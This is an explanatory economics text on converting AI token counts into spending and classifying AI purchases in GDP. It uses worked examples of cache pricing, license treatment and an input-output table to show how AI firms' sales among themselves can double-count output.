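Few analysts have invoices for a whole market, so they use price series. Ramp publishes the effective price that American businesses on its platform pay for a million tokens. Roytburg reports that it fell 41 percent, from a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the fall partly to price cuts and partly to customers moving to cheaper models. OpenAI had cut the price of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent, and the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. Because the series reflects both changes, it is suitable for converting tokens into dollars, but it isn't a price index for AI of constant quality.

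Average prices differ widely between companies. In September, businesses paid OpenAI $0.48 per million tokens and Anthropic $0.90. If these two were the whole market, an average of $0.68 would mean that OpenAI processed about 52 percent of the tokens but received about 37 percent of the money. Ranking AI companies by tokens can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by revenue.

Applying Ramp's figures to Google's API traffic gives a rough first estimate of annual spending. At 32 billion tokens a minute, a year's traffic is about 16.8 quadrillion tokens. That would cost $11 billion at the average price of $0.68 per million tokens, $8 billion at OpenAI's price and $15 billion at Anthropic's. An input price of $4.00 would give $67 billion. Google's customers and models differ from those in Ramp's data, so the true figure may fall outside the $8 billion to $15 billion range.

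The same multiplication fails for China. At $0.68 per million tokens, 500 trillion tokens a day would cost $124 billion a year. But Yang reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged only $0.42 per million for output from one of its models, and output is normally the most expensive type of token. Much of the Chinese total is also video, which needs its own prices. An average price reflects a particular mix of models, customers and token types, so multiplying it by a token total works only if the total has a similar mix.

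Silicon Data, a market-data company, publishes another series, its token expenditure index. Rogelberg reported in June 2026 that by this index spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had dropped more than 90 percent since 2023. Roytburg, however, lists the index alongside Ramp's price series as evidence that tokens are getting cheaper, and notes that it started to fall around June. Anyone using the index should therefore first check whether it measures total spending or spending per token. If it measures total spending, the analyst can use its growth directly. If it measures spending per token, the analyst still has to multiply by the number of tokens, and a doubling would mean that buyers had moved to much more expensive models.

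According to figures from the consulting firm Bain, which Rogelberg also quotes, token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while token consumption grew 450 percent, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending therefore grew to about 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5). Someone looking only at the price would have expected spending to halve, while someone looking only at token counts would have overestimated it by a factor of two.

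A working paper described in Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, found that the growing use of cached tokens had held spending below what it would otherwise have been, even as token use and the posted prices of the most advanced models rose. The paper is apparently *AI Premium*, by Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026), which is mainly about how stock prices respond to the growth of AI. The paper's data cover 380 trillion tokens, according to Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026).

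Studies of the same market can report different price trends because list prices can move differently from the prices buyers pay. In 2025 the economists Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng reported a roughly constant average price per token. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* points out that their series averages list prices, weighted by tokens, because their public data did not show what buyers paid. When the share of cached tokens rises, that average can stay flat while the price buyers pay falls.

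The working paper's result may not hold for AI spending as a whole. Its OpenRouter data represent only about 2 percent of that spending, according to the Times article, and OpenRouter's customers may cache more than others do. The comparison with what spending "would otherwise have been" also depends on what buyers would have done without the caching discount. Few developers would re-send the same text dozens of times at full price, so valuing all those tokens at the uncached price exaggerates the savings.

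### Adding subscriptions

Subscription spending is the number of subscribers multiplied by the fee, however many tokens they use. In the climate-model experiment, the three models on subscriptions used 41 percent of all recorded input tokens but added nothing to the metered bill. Pricing such tokens at API rates can greatly overstate spending. The cybersecurity company Elisity has a flat-rate plan for 150 users, and its marketing chief told the Times that spending would quadruple if the provider charged by the token. An analyst who valued Elisity's tokens at API prices would therefore report about four times what it pays, and adding the subscription fee would count the same use twice.

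The shift from flat rates to metered billing also breaks the link between tokens and spending. Anthropic replaced its flat-rate enterprise plan with charges for actual use, DigitalToday reported, after some subscribers to its $200-a-month plan had been running agents around the clock. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot began moving in June 2026 to credits based on token counts and each model's API price, according to The Decoder. When a customer switches, a series that covers only metered billing rises by the full amount of the new bill, although the customer's spending rises only by the difference between the new bill and the old fee.

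### A worked example

Suppose a software company uses 100 billion tokens in a month, of which 90 percent are cache reads, 7.5 percent are cache writes, 1.5 percent are uncached input and 1 percent are output. It sends 40 billion through the API to an expensive model at the July 2026 list prices given above, and 40 billion to a cheaper model that costs a fifth as much for every type of token. Employees use the other 20 billion on the expensive model through 62 subscriptions at $100 a month each.

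An analyst who knows only the total and the output share might charge every input token $5.00 and every output token $25.00. That gives $5.20 per million tokens, or $520,000. Correcting one assumption at a time brings the estimate down:

| Estimate | Monthly spending | Times actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens at list prices for input and output | $520,000 | 7.9 |
| Cache reads and writes at their own prices | $124,375 | 1.9 |
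| 40 billion tokens moved to the cheaper model | $84,575 | 1.3 |
| Fees instead of API prices for subscription use | $65,900 | 1.0 |

With the cache priced correctly, the average cost on the expensive model is $1.24 per million tokens: $0.45 for cache reads, $0.47 for cache writes, $0.08 for uncached input and $0.25 for output. The 40 billion API tokens on that model cost $49,750, and the same number on the cheaper model cost $9,950. The subscriptions add $6,200, about a quarter of what their tokens would cost through the API, as at Elisity. Actual spending is $65,900, or $0.66 per million tokens, close to Ramp's average for September.

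Caching accounts for most of the correction, so the cached share is the most important figure to check. If cache reads made up 80 percent of the tokens instead of 90, and cache writes made up the difference, the average price on the expensive model would rise 46 percent, to $1.82.

Mistakes in this conversion often show up in the effective price. If it is near the list price for input, the analyst has usually ignored caching. If it is below the model's cache-read price, $0.50 here, the total includes free or subscription tokens, or tokens from a cheaper model. Another mistake in this example would be to reduce Ramp's $0.68 for caching. That price already reflects the discount, so cutting it by a further 90 percent would put the company's spending at about $6,800, roughly a tenth of the true amount.

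## Deciding whether an AI purchase is a final good, an investment or an input

Two customers can pay an AI company the same amount and change GDP by different amounts. A household's subscription is a final purchase, so it adds to GDP directly. A company usually buys AI as an input, and the price of what the company sells already includes that cost. But the purchase can also help create an asset that the company keeps, which counts as investment. An analyst therefore has to sort AI spending by buyer and use before including it in a GDP estimate.

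### The procedure

Three questions settle most cases.

1. Who pays? A household's purchase is household consumption, and a foreign customer's purchase is an export. Both are final demand. A freelancer who buys a subscription for work counts as a business. If nobody pays, there is no purchase to classify.
2. If the buyer is a business or a government agency, does the purchase provide or help create something the buyer will use in production for more than a year? If so, the result is investment. If not, a business's purchase is an input, and a government's becomes part of government consumption.
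3. Is the seller abroad? If so, the analyst subtracts the amount as an import, whatever the answers to the first two questions.

The table applies the questions to six cases. It shows how a $100 purchase changes GDP if everything else stays the same, including the prices the buyer charges.

| Purchase | What the accounts record | GDP, domestic seller | GDP, foreign seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household subscription | Household consumption | +$100 | $0 |
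| Company's pay-per-use calls to answer customers' emails | Input | $0 | −$100 |
| Calls by an agent building software the firm keeps | Input to software, which is investment | +$100 | $0 |
| Computing for a training run | Input to a model, which is investment | +$100 | $0 |
| Government contract for a chatbot | Government consumption | +$100 | $0 |
| Free account | No purchase | $0 | $0 |

The email calls only move money from the buyer's profit to the AI provider, like the extra tokens in the earlier code-generator example. This lowers GDP if the provider is abroad. If the calls help the buyer sell more, the extra sales raise GDP.

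An analyst who has only a provider's revenue by product can start by separating API revenue from subscription revenue. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga explain in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that API customers are typically companies that build AI into their software or automate their own work, while both companies and consumers pay subscription fees for finished applications. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues estimate in *Is Software Eating the World?* (2026) that worldwide revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion for API access and $19 billion for applications. Nearly all household spending is therefore in the $19 billion. Neither figure shows how much business spending went into lasting assets, because that depends on how buyers used the service.

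### Licenses and cloud contracts

Statistical agencies classify borderline cases under the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard. The UN Economic and Social Council recommended a new edition in a June 2025 resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The IMF's *国际货币基金组织国际收支统计委员会2025年年度报告*, the annual report of its committee on balance-of-payments statistics, gives 2029–30 as the recommended period for adopting the new edition. Many published GDP figures will therefore follow the older rules for some years.

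In the new edition, AI systems are a type of software. The United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft chapter on digitalization, encourages countries to report AI separately within that category. The OECD notes that AI investment does not yet have a standard definition as a separate asset category, so countries' totals may cover different things.

For purchased software, the main test is the length of the license. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing* treats a license of a year or more as investment and a shorter one as an input, so the three-month license in BEA's code-generator example was an input. The guidance groups one-year licenses with longer ones because many renew automatically and the two can rarely be separated in business records.

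The same AI service can count as an input or an investment, depending on the contract. Suppose a company pays $30 a month for each of 500 employees to use a chatbot, or $180,000 a year. If it pays month by month, the spending is an input. If it buys a one-year license at the same price, the spending is software investment, and GDP is $180,000 higher for the same service. Net value added is the same either way, because the license runs out within the year and its depreciation cancels the gain. The shift from flat rates to metered billing could therefore lower measured GDP without any fall in AI use, if the old plans included licenses of a year or more.

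The United Nations draft counts a subscription from a software publisher as an asset if it comes with a long-term license, but it is often unclear whether an online subscription includes one. By the working group's reasoning, a company that uses the publisher's model through a cloud provider is renting software, and the cloud provider holds the license. Pay-per-use calls involve no long-term license, so they are services.

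Under the United Nations draft, a customer that has long-term, dedicated use of a cloud server and bears the operating risk is the server's economic owner. The server is then the customer's investment, and the contract is a financial lease, which works like a loan to buy the server. Some AI developers' multi-year contracts for clusters of chips may meet this test. If they do, subtracting the payments from the developer's revenue as inputs understates its value added, and counting the chips as investment by both the developer and the cloud provider counts them twice.

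### Software a firm keeps

In a counterpart to BEA's example of the in-house application, the telecommunications company pays a software designer $100 for the application instead. The designer uses $20 of rent, electricity and other inputs, so its value added is $80 and its suppliers' is $20. Investment and GDP are the same as in the in-house version, where all the value added belongs to the telecommunications company. Highfill and colleagues divide the value of the in-house application into $50 of research and development (R&D) and $50 of software, both of which are investment.

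A firm whose agent writes software for the firm's own use is developing that software in-house, so the API calls are an input to an asset. The United Nations' draft chapter on the capital account values such software at an estimated market price or, failing that, at cost. Suppose the engineers' pay comes to $40,000 and the agent's calls to $10,000. Valued at cost, the investment is $50,000, of which $40,000 is the firm's value added and $10,000 is the AI provider's (ignoring the provider's own inputs). An analyst who treats the calls as a running cost and counts only the engineers' time will put investment and GDP $10,000 too low. Adding the calls to the $50,000 as separate "AI investment" would count them twice.

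Coding work counts as investment when it develops new software or extends existing software, while ordinary repairs are an input. The bug fix described earlier is an input, but a new feature that the firm will use for years is investment. A provider's statistics on programming tokens usually cannot separate repairs from investment.

Wasted tokens can add to GDP when a firm writes software for its own use, because that software has no buyer and is valued at cost. If the agent uses 40 percent more tokens to write the same program, the cost of the calls rises from $10,000 to $14,000, investment rises from $50,000 to $54,000 and GDP rises by $4,000. In BEA's code-generator example, by contrast, extra tokens left GDP at $100 because the buyer paid the same price for the program.

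By contrast, the cost method understates investment when agents replace engineers. If the firm can produce the same program with $10,000 of engineers' time and $10,000 of calls, recorded investment falls from $50,000 to $20,000. Coyle and Poquiz see the same problem with AI-generated designs, text and video, which can cost almost nothing to make. They don't consider market prices a reliable substitute, because one unit of such work is hard to define. If recorded software investment falls in an industry whose spending on coding agents is rising, the cost method may be the reason.

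### Training runs and data

A training run produces a model, which is software, and the research behind it is R&D. Both count as investment. The cost of R&D includes unsuccessful projects, so a failed training run can count too. The one-year test still applies, so a model that its developer withdraws after eight months would seem to fail it, although knowledge that carries over to the next model could qualify as R&D.

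The new edition also treats data as an asset if the owner will use it for more than a year, which creates a risk of double counting. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* recommends leaving the cost of training datasets out of the value of a developer's own model, because the accounts will already include that cost as data. The United Nations draft allows an exception for data that a developer assembles for one model and cannot use again.

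Suppose a training run costs $60 million in rented computing, $25 million in staff time and $15 million for a reusable dataset. Investment is $100 million, made up of an $85 million model and a $15 million dataset. Including the dataset in the model's value as well would count it twice and give $115 million.

Part of the $60 million in rent pays for wear on chips, which the accounts already recorded as investment when the cloud company bought them. GDP includes both the chips and the model because it is a gross measure.

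Rented chip time helps build an asset when it is used to train a model, but it is an input when it is used to answer customers' requests. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of computing goes to research, which would count about $110 billion of their $219 billion estimate for 2025 as investment.

### Government contracts and free accounts

Most government services have no price, so accountants value them at what they cost to provide. A $1 million contract for a chatbot that answers taxpayers' questions is an input to the tax agency's services, but it raises their cost, and therefore government consumption, by $1 million. If the agency instead pays for a custom system that it will use for years, the payment is government investment. Valuing services at cost also makes savings look like lower output. If the chatbot replaces $3 million of staff time, the agency's output in current dollars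 falls by $2 million, even if taxpayers get equally good answers.

Free accounts add nothing to household consumption because users pay nothing, but the cost of serving them appears elsewhere in the national accounts. Suppose an AI company spends $30 million on cloud computing for its free users. Its value added is $30 million lower and the cloud company's is $30 million higher, so GDP does not change. Coyle and Poquiz list several proposals for counting free use. One is to treat the cost of providing the service as household consumption, which would add $30 million to GDP here. Another is to value free accounts at the price of the paid version. For the roughly 385 million ChatGPT users who did not subscribe in May 2025, a fee of $20 a month would come to about $92 billion a year. That is probably far too high, since these users had chosen not to pay.

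Free chatbot accounts can still lead to entries under other headings. If the service shows advertisements, the advertiser's payment is an input to whatever the advertiser sells. Under the United Nations draft, a user who agrees to data collection is not producing anything, so the national accounts record no exchange of data for chatbot answers. But the company's spending on recording and organizing that data counts as investment if the company will use the data for more than a year.

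### Buying AI from abroad

An American company's sale of AI to a foreign business is final demand in the US accounts, because it is an export, even if the buyer uses the service as an input. In the buyer's country it is an import. Deciding where the seller is can be difficult, since the data center, the billing office and the headquarters may be in three different countries.

In principle the seller's location is where the service is produced, but even providers can't always tell where that is, because they move work between data centers. The working group therefore considers it more practical to follow actual payments. In one of its examples, users in country A pay $100 to a cloud company's headquarters in country C, which sends $60 to the subsidiary in country B that runs the data center. If accountants follow production, country B exports $100 of services and sends $40 of profit to country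 C. If they follow payments, country C exports $100 and imports $60 from country B.

Country A imports $100 under either method, so its GDP is the same. Leaving other inputs aside, country B's GDP is $100 by the first method and $60 by the second, while country C's is zero by the first and $40 by the second. The method therefore matters most for countries that host data centers or headquarters.

If the users in country A instead pay a local subsidiary that runs a data center there, there is no import. Any profit the subsidiary sends to its foreign parent is income leaving the country, which GDP does not subtract. Analysts should therefore check which company issued the invoice, because the AI developer's nationality doesn't determine whether the purchase is an import.

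Small purchases are the easiest to miss. The working group warns that business surveys may not cover households' use of foreign cloud services well. If households spend $1 billion on foreign chatbots, and statisticians count that spending in consumption but not in imports, measured GDP will be $1 billion too high.

### The case for treating pay-per-use AI as rented capital

Bontadini and colleagues argue that the standard treatment of pay-per-use AI hides how much capital AI-using industries employ. They distinguish two kinds of purchase that can look identical on an invoice. In Type 2a, a firm uses up AI services in current production, such as calls that sort incoming mail. In Type 2b, it uses the same services to build something lasting, such as a custom model.

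They ask for no new principle for Type 2b because existing rules make the custom model an investment. Agencies only have to find the service fees that went into it. Missing those fees lowers measured GDP, as it did with the $10,000 of agent calls above.

Their argument about rented capital concerns Type 2a. A firm that calls a model is using chips, software and data that would be its own capital if it had bought them, so the fee is, in economic terms, largely rent for capital. In the accounts, that rent is part of the provider's value added, as with the rented servers discussed earlier. An industry that moves from its own AI systems to API calls therefore has lower measured value added, even if it makes the same product in the same way.

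Take a firm with $100 of sales and $50 of pay, and assume for simplicity that its whole AI bill pays for the provider's capital:

| | Standard treatment | AI fee treated as capital income |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's sales | $100 | $100 |
| AI services subtracted as an input | $10 | $0 |
| Other inputs | $20 | $20 |
| Firm's value added | $70 | $80 |
| of which pay | $50 | $50 |
| of which operating surplus | $20 | $30 |
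| AI provider's value added | $10 | $0 |
| Total value added | $80 | $80 |

The firm's ratio of capital income to pay rises from 0.4 to 0.6. To make the correction, Bontadini and colleagues add AI payments to the using industry's capital income and subtract them from the AI producers'. The economy-wide total stays roughly the same, but the standard figures understate how capital-intensive AI-using industries are, and can also understate their productivity growth while spending on AI is rising quickly. The total is less reliable if AI companies have enough market power to charge well above their costs, because the economy's overall capital share may then be too high.

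The correction in the table is an upper limit because an AI provider's price also has to cover its engineers and electricity. Bontadini and colleagues describe only part of the payment as a return on capital.

There is a good case for the standard treatment. In the draft rules in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), a company that rents out equipment under an operating lease remains its economic owner because it keeps the risks. Pay-per-use AI fits this description, since a customer can stop calling a model at any time and the provider bears the loss if its chips then stand idle. If payments for AI were counted as capital income, the same reasoning would apply to payments for rented offices and trucks, and even to part of the electricity bill, since a power station is capital too. Correcting only for AI would make AI-using industries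 hard to compare with the rest.

In practice, nobody observes the stock of capital behind a firm's API calls, because the same chips serve many customers. An agency would have to estimate that stock from an uncertain rental price, whereas it can read the payment for the calls directly from the invoice.

Bontadini and colleagues accept that recording capital where its owner is suits questions about ownership, but they argue that it misleads anyone studying how industries produce things. The standard treatment is better for measuring AI companies' share of GDP, because published GDP and industry figures use it. For comparing productivity across industries, it makes sense to show value added both with the AI bill subtracted and with it added back. Gross output per hour is a useful check, because it doesn't change when a firm switches from its own AI systems to rented ones and its sales and hours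 stay the same. If value added per hour falls while gross output per hour holds steady, the switch may explain the fall.

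## Removing double counting with an input-output table

AI companies sell to one another, and some buy from their own customers. Once an analyst knows which purchases are inputs, they still have to subtract each one exactly once. An input-output table, which lists what every producer buys from every other producer, makes this possible even when sales run in a circle. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method, also showed how to trace a household's payment back through all the firms that helped produce what it bought.

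### One tax return, five firms

Suppose a household pays a tax adviser $100 to prepare its tax return. The adviser pays an agent company $40 for software that reads the documents and drafts the return. The agent company pays a model lab $30 for API calls, and the lab pays the agent company $5 for coding help. The lab also pays a cloud firm $18 for computing, and the cloud firm pays a power company $3 for electricity. All five firms are in one country, and each uses up what it buys within the period.

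| Seller (rows), buyer (columns) | Tax adviser | Agent company | Model lab | Cloud firm | Power company | Household | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| Agent company | $40 | 0 | $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $45 |
| Model lab | 0 | $30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Cloud firm | 0 | 0 | $18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $18 |
| Power company | 0 | 0 | 0 | $3 | 0 | 0 | $3 |
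| Inputs bought | $40 | $30 | $23 | $3 | 0 | | $96 |
| Value added | $60 | $15 | $7 | $15 | $3 | | $100 |

A firm's row shows whom it sells to, and its column shows whom it buys from. Its value added is the total of its row minus the inputs in its column. The five firms sell $196 in all, but their combined value added is $100, the amount the household paid.

The agent company, the lab and the cloud firm are the AI firms in this example. Together they sell $93 and add $37 of value. The $37 can be checked without looking at what they sell one another. It equals the $40 they sell to outsiders (the adviser) minus the $3 they buy from outsiders (the power company). The other $53 of their sales is trade among themselves.

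A common mistake is to count a sale between AI firms as the seller's output but not as the buyer's input. The lab might book the $5 of coding help as an engineering expense, for example, and the analyst might not recognize it as a purchase from another firm. The lab's value added then comes out at $12 instead of $7, and the total for all five firms is $105. If the total is more than final buyers paid, an input is missing.

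### Input coefficients and the Leontief inverse

The table describes a single purchase. To find how much AI is in any other purchase from these firms, the analyst divides each entry in a firm's column by that firm's total sales. The results are the input coefficients, and the table of them is called A. The last row gives value added per dollar of sales.

| Bought from | Tax adviser | Agent company | Model lab | Cloud firm | Power company |
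|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent company | 0.400 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| Model lab | 0 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud firm | 0 | 0 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Power company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Value added | 0.600 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.833 | 1.000 |

The agent company, for example, spends two-thirds of each dollar it receives on the lab's model and keeps one-third as value added.

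Let x be the list of the firms' total sales and f the list of what final buyers purchase from each of them. Here f is $100 for the adviser and zero for the others. Every sale goes either to another firm or to a final buyer, so

x = Ax + f

where Ax is what the firms sell to one another. Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ f

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, and a spreadsheet can compute it with a built-in function. Each column lists the sales by every firm that lie behind one dollar of final purchases:

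| Sales by | $1 of tax advice | $1 of agent software | $1 of model use | $1 of cloud computing | $1 of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent company | 0.45 | 1.125 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 |
| Model lab | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud firm | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 1 | 0 |
| Power company | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Total | 1.96 | 2.40 | 2.10 | 1.167 | 1 |

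Multiplying the tax-advice column by $100 gives back the five firms' sales of $100, $45, $30, $18 and $3. The column's total, 1.96, is the output multiplier. A trade association could truthfully say that each dollar spent on tax advice supports $1.96 of business, but only $1 of that is production.

The calculation assumes that each firm's spending on inputs stays proportional to its sales, for example that the agent company's payments to the lab double when its sales double. Last year's table can therefore be badly out of date for a firm whose pipelines now make far more calls per job.

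### Solving the loop

The agent company and the lab supply each other, so neither firm's sales can be worked out before the other's. Two equations settle it. Let G be the agent company's sales and M the lab's. The agent company sells $40 to the adviser and also receives a sixth of whatever the lab earns. The lab receives two-thirds of whatever the agent company earns:

G = 40 + M/6

M = 2G/3

Putting the second equation into the first gives G = 40 + G/9, so G is $45 and M is $30.

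Tracing the payments gives the same result. The agent company spends $26.67 of the adviser's $40 with the lab, the lab spends $4.44 of that with the agent company, the agent company spends $2.96 of that with the lab, and so on. One-ninth of the money returns to the agent company each round, so its sales are 40 × (1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …), which is 40 × 9/8, or $45. The first three terms add up to $44.94.

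The amount the two firms bill each other doesn't affect what they produce for others. If each raises its bill to the other by $20, so that the lab charges $50 and the agent company charges $25 for coding help, the AI firms' combined sales rise from $93 to $133. But the agent company still adds $15 of value (40 + 25 − 50) and the lab still adds $7 (50 − 18 − 25). Two AI companies with matching contracts can both report fast growth this way.

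### Why the shares of a dollar add up to one

To turn sales into value added, the analyst multiplies each row of the Leontief inverse by that firm's value added per dollar of sales. The result shows who earns each final dollar:

| Value added by | $1 of tax advice | $1 of agent software | $1 of model use | $1 of cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax adviser | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent company | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0 |
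| Model lab | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.2625 | 0 |
| Cloud firm | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.833 |
| Power company | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.167 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI firms earn 37 cents of each dollar a household spends on tax advice. They would earn 92.5 cents of each dollar if the household bought the agent software directly.

Every column adds up to one because a firm pays part of each dollar of sales to suppliers and keeps the rest as value added. The suppliers do the same with what they receive. The amount still passing between firms shrinks at every step, even around the loop, until the whole dollar has become some firm's value added.

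Let u be a row of ones and v the row of value added per dollar of sales. A firm's value added per dollar of sales is one minus the sum of its input coefficients, so v = u − uA = u(I − A). Multiplying both sides on the right by (I − A)⁻¹ gives v(I − A)⁻¹ = u.

Imports reduce the domestic total. If the cloud firm were abroad, the $18 would be an import, and the domestic shares of a dollar of tax advice would add up to 0.82.

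Because of the same property, an analyst who multiplies the inverse by the AI firms' sales, instead of by final purchases, will assign $45 of value added to the agent company's sales, $30 to the lab's and $18 to the cloud firm's. The total of $93 is labeled value added but includes the whole double count. Sales are the right starting point for Domar weights (a producer's sales divided by GDP), which economists use to trace productivity gains, but these weights are not shares of GDP.

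Investment has to go into f as well. Suppose $8 of the lab's cloud bill pays for training a model that the lab will use for several years. The model is an asset, so the lab's output rises by $8, the AI firms' value added rises from $37 to $45, and GDP rises to $108. The payment to the cloud firm is $18 whether or not part of it is for training, so the analyst has to classify the purchase before doing any matrix algebra.

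### The same work under different arrangements

A good measure of production should not change when firms only rearrange who bills whom. In the table below, the household's $100 and the adviser's $40 bill stay fixed while the billing arrangements among the AI firms vary.

| Arrangement | AI firms' sales | AI firms' value added | Sales per dollar of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | $93 | $37 | 2.5 |
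| Reseller between agent company and lab | $125 | $37 | 3.4 |
| Agent company and lab merge | $58 | $37 | 1.6 |
| All three AI firms merge | $40 | $37 | 1.1 |
| Adviser pays the lab directly | $63 | $37 | 1.7 |
| Pipeline uses a third more calls | $109 | $36 | 3.0 |

The agent company now buys its API calls through a marketplace, which resells them for $32 and passes $30 on to the lab. AI sales rise by $32, but the marketplace adds only $2 of value, which comes out of the agent company's $15 of value added. If the marketplace reported only its $2 fee as revenue, AI sales would be $95, so its accounting policy alone changes the total by $30.

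When the agent company and the lab merge, the $30 and $5 they used to pay each other disappear from published revenue. The merged company sells $40 to the adviser, buys $18 of computing and adds $22 of value, the same total as the two companies added separately.

Reversing these changes shows how misleading sales growth can be. If the merged company split in two, and the new agent company then started buying through a reseller, AI sales would grow 116 percent, from $58 to $125, with no change in what the household received or in the value the AI firms added.

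Some agent software lets customers connect their own API accounts. The adviser then pays the lab $30 for the calls and the agent company only $10 for the software. The lab's sales don't change. The agent company's sales fall from $45 to $15, but its value added is still $15 because it no longer buys any calls.

In the last case, the pipeline makes a third more calls to draft the same return, and the lab's bill to the agent company rises from $30 to $40. The cloud bill rises to $24 and the power bill to $4. AI sales grow 17 percent, but AI value added falls by a dollar because the extra calls use another dollar of electricity and nobody outside the group pays more for the result. The agent company's value added drops from $15 to $5. An analyst who saw only the lab's and the cloud firm's accounts would conclude that AI was growing rapidly.

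### Calls within one establishment

The merger works as it does partly because the System of National Accounts measures output by establishment, roughly a single workplace with one main activity, and excludes whatever an establishment makes and uses up itself in the same period. The main exception is an asset the establishment makes for its own use, such as the telecommunications company's in-house application in BEA's example.

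Agent pipelines create many such internal flows. If a lab's own staff use its model to answer a customer's question, and the main agent starts ten subagents, each subagent's call is a step in producing one answer. Accountants record the answer if somebody buys it, and the computing and electricity the lab bought from others. They don't record the calls, just as they don't record a clerk passing a file to a colleague. But the lab's token count includes the tokens from every call.

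If the merged agent company and lab remain separate establishments within one company, the rules can still treat what one supplies to the other as output, provided the receiving establishment takes on the risk of using it. The AI industry's output in the national accounts might then stay close to $93, while the published revenues of the merged company ($40) and the cloud firm ($18) total only $58. When comparing the two sources, it helps to check which unit each one uses before looking for an economic explanation of the gap.

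Flows inside an establishment can still be worth estimating. *Counting AI*, a set of proposals for US statistics from the Brookings think tank, recommends recording the value of AI services that a firm produces for itself, such as an insurer's own model for processing claims. This would show how much AI the insurance industry uses. Recording these services would also raise gross output and inputs by the same amount, so value added would not change. An analyst who added the estimated services to AI's value added without subtracting them from the insurer's would count them twice.

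### Gross output in the Soviet Union and China

Whole economies have used gross totals as their main measure of industrial success. Harrison (1989), in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, defines the Soviet "gross value of output" as the revenue of every industrial enterprise plus turnover taxes, a form of sales tax. This measure counted sales between enterprises twice, so splitting one enterprise into two that traded with each other would raise the total, and merging them would lower it, as with the agent company and the lab.

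Soviet gross production figures included a lot of double counting. *Official Soviet Data on Industrial Production* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) estimates that Soviet industry had gross production of 1,040 billion rubles in 1955 and net production of 500 billion. Nutter and his colleagues derived the gross figure from a Soviet economist's statement that net production was 48 percent of gross. Both figures include 242 billion rubles of turnover taxes. Excluding these taxes, which they thought gave a better comparison with American value added, leaves 798 billion and 258 billion, or about three rubles of gross production for each ruble of net. Not all of the difference was double counting within industry, since factories also bought materials from farms.

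*Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* (Harrison, 2000) reports that Soviet planners set production targets in gross output and rewarded enterprises for meeting them. Managers responded by pressing for high official prices on new products, which made the targets easier to reach. Much the same thing happened at companies that ranked employees by token use, where a gross figure also became a goal and people found easy ways to raise it.

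Soviet industrial production grew more than 11-fold between 1928 and 1950 according to official figures, but only 3-fold to 7-fold according to most Western estimates. Double counting can't explain all of this gap, and nobody has isolated its share. Harrison lists several other causes, including the disappearance of small workshops that the early figures had left out, and says that Western scholars attributed the rest to hidden inflation.

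Double counting can even make growth look too slow. During the Second World War, Soviet output of finished weapons grew faster than the materials used to make them. Harrison estimated in 1989 that gross munitions output in 1944 was about 4.4 times its 1940 level, while net output may have been up to 6.5 times as high, an upper limit that depends on strong assumptions. He also suggested that enterprises may have become more self-sufficient, which would have reduced sales between them. Similarly, if AI companies stopped renting computing and built their own data centers, their combined revenue would grow more slowly than their value added.

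American intelligence analysts tried to avoid the problem by not using the official ruble totals. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* describes indexes that combine physical quantities of sample products with fixed prices and value-added weights. These indexes grew substantially more slowly than the official ones.

The five-firm table can supply such weights for AI. Suppose the volume of model calls doubles in a year while the volumes of agent software and cloud computing each grow 10 percent. AI output grows 39 percent if agent software, model calls and cloud computing are weighted by sales ($45, $30 and $18), and 27 percent if they are weighted by value added ($15, $7 and $15).

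Even the lower figure may be too high. Harrison used similar weights for Soviet industry and called the method an undesirable compromise, because it applies value-added weights to gross output growth, which assumes that each industry's inputs grow in step with its output. That assumption fails for agent pipelines. If the agent company delivers 10 percent more software but uses twice as many calls, its own contribution has grown by less than 10 percent and may have fallen.

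China's gross industrial output followed a similar rule with a clearer boundary. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Explanatory Notes on Main Statistical Indicators*, the unit is the legally separate enterprise. Half-finished goods count when an enterprise sells them but not when they move between its own workshops, apart from changes in stocks. In an earlier edition, the bureau acknowledged that double counting "does occur among different enterprises."

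Suppose a textile mill spins 60 yuan of yarn, weaves it into 100 yuan of cloth, and reports 100 yuan. If the spinning workshop becomes a separate enterprise and sells its yarn to the weavers, the two enterprises report 160 yuan for the same cloth. If the weavers' customer supplies the yarn instead, the weavers report only a processing fee, perhaps 40 yuan. The agent company's revenue falls in the same way when the adviser pays the lab directly.

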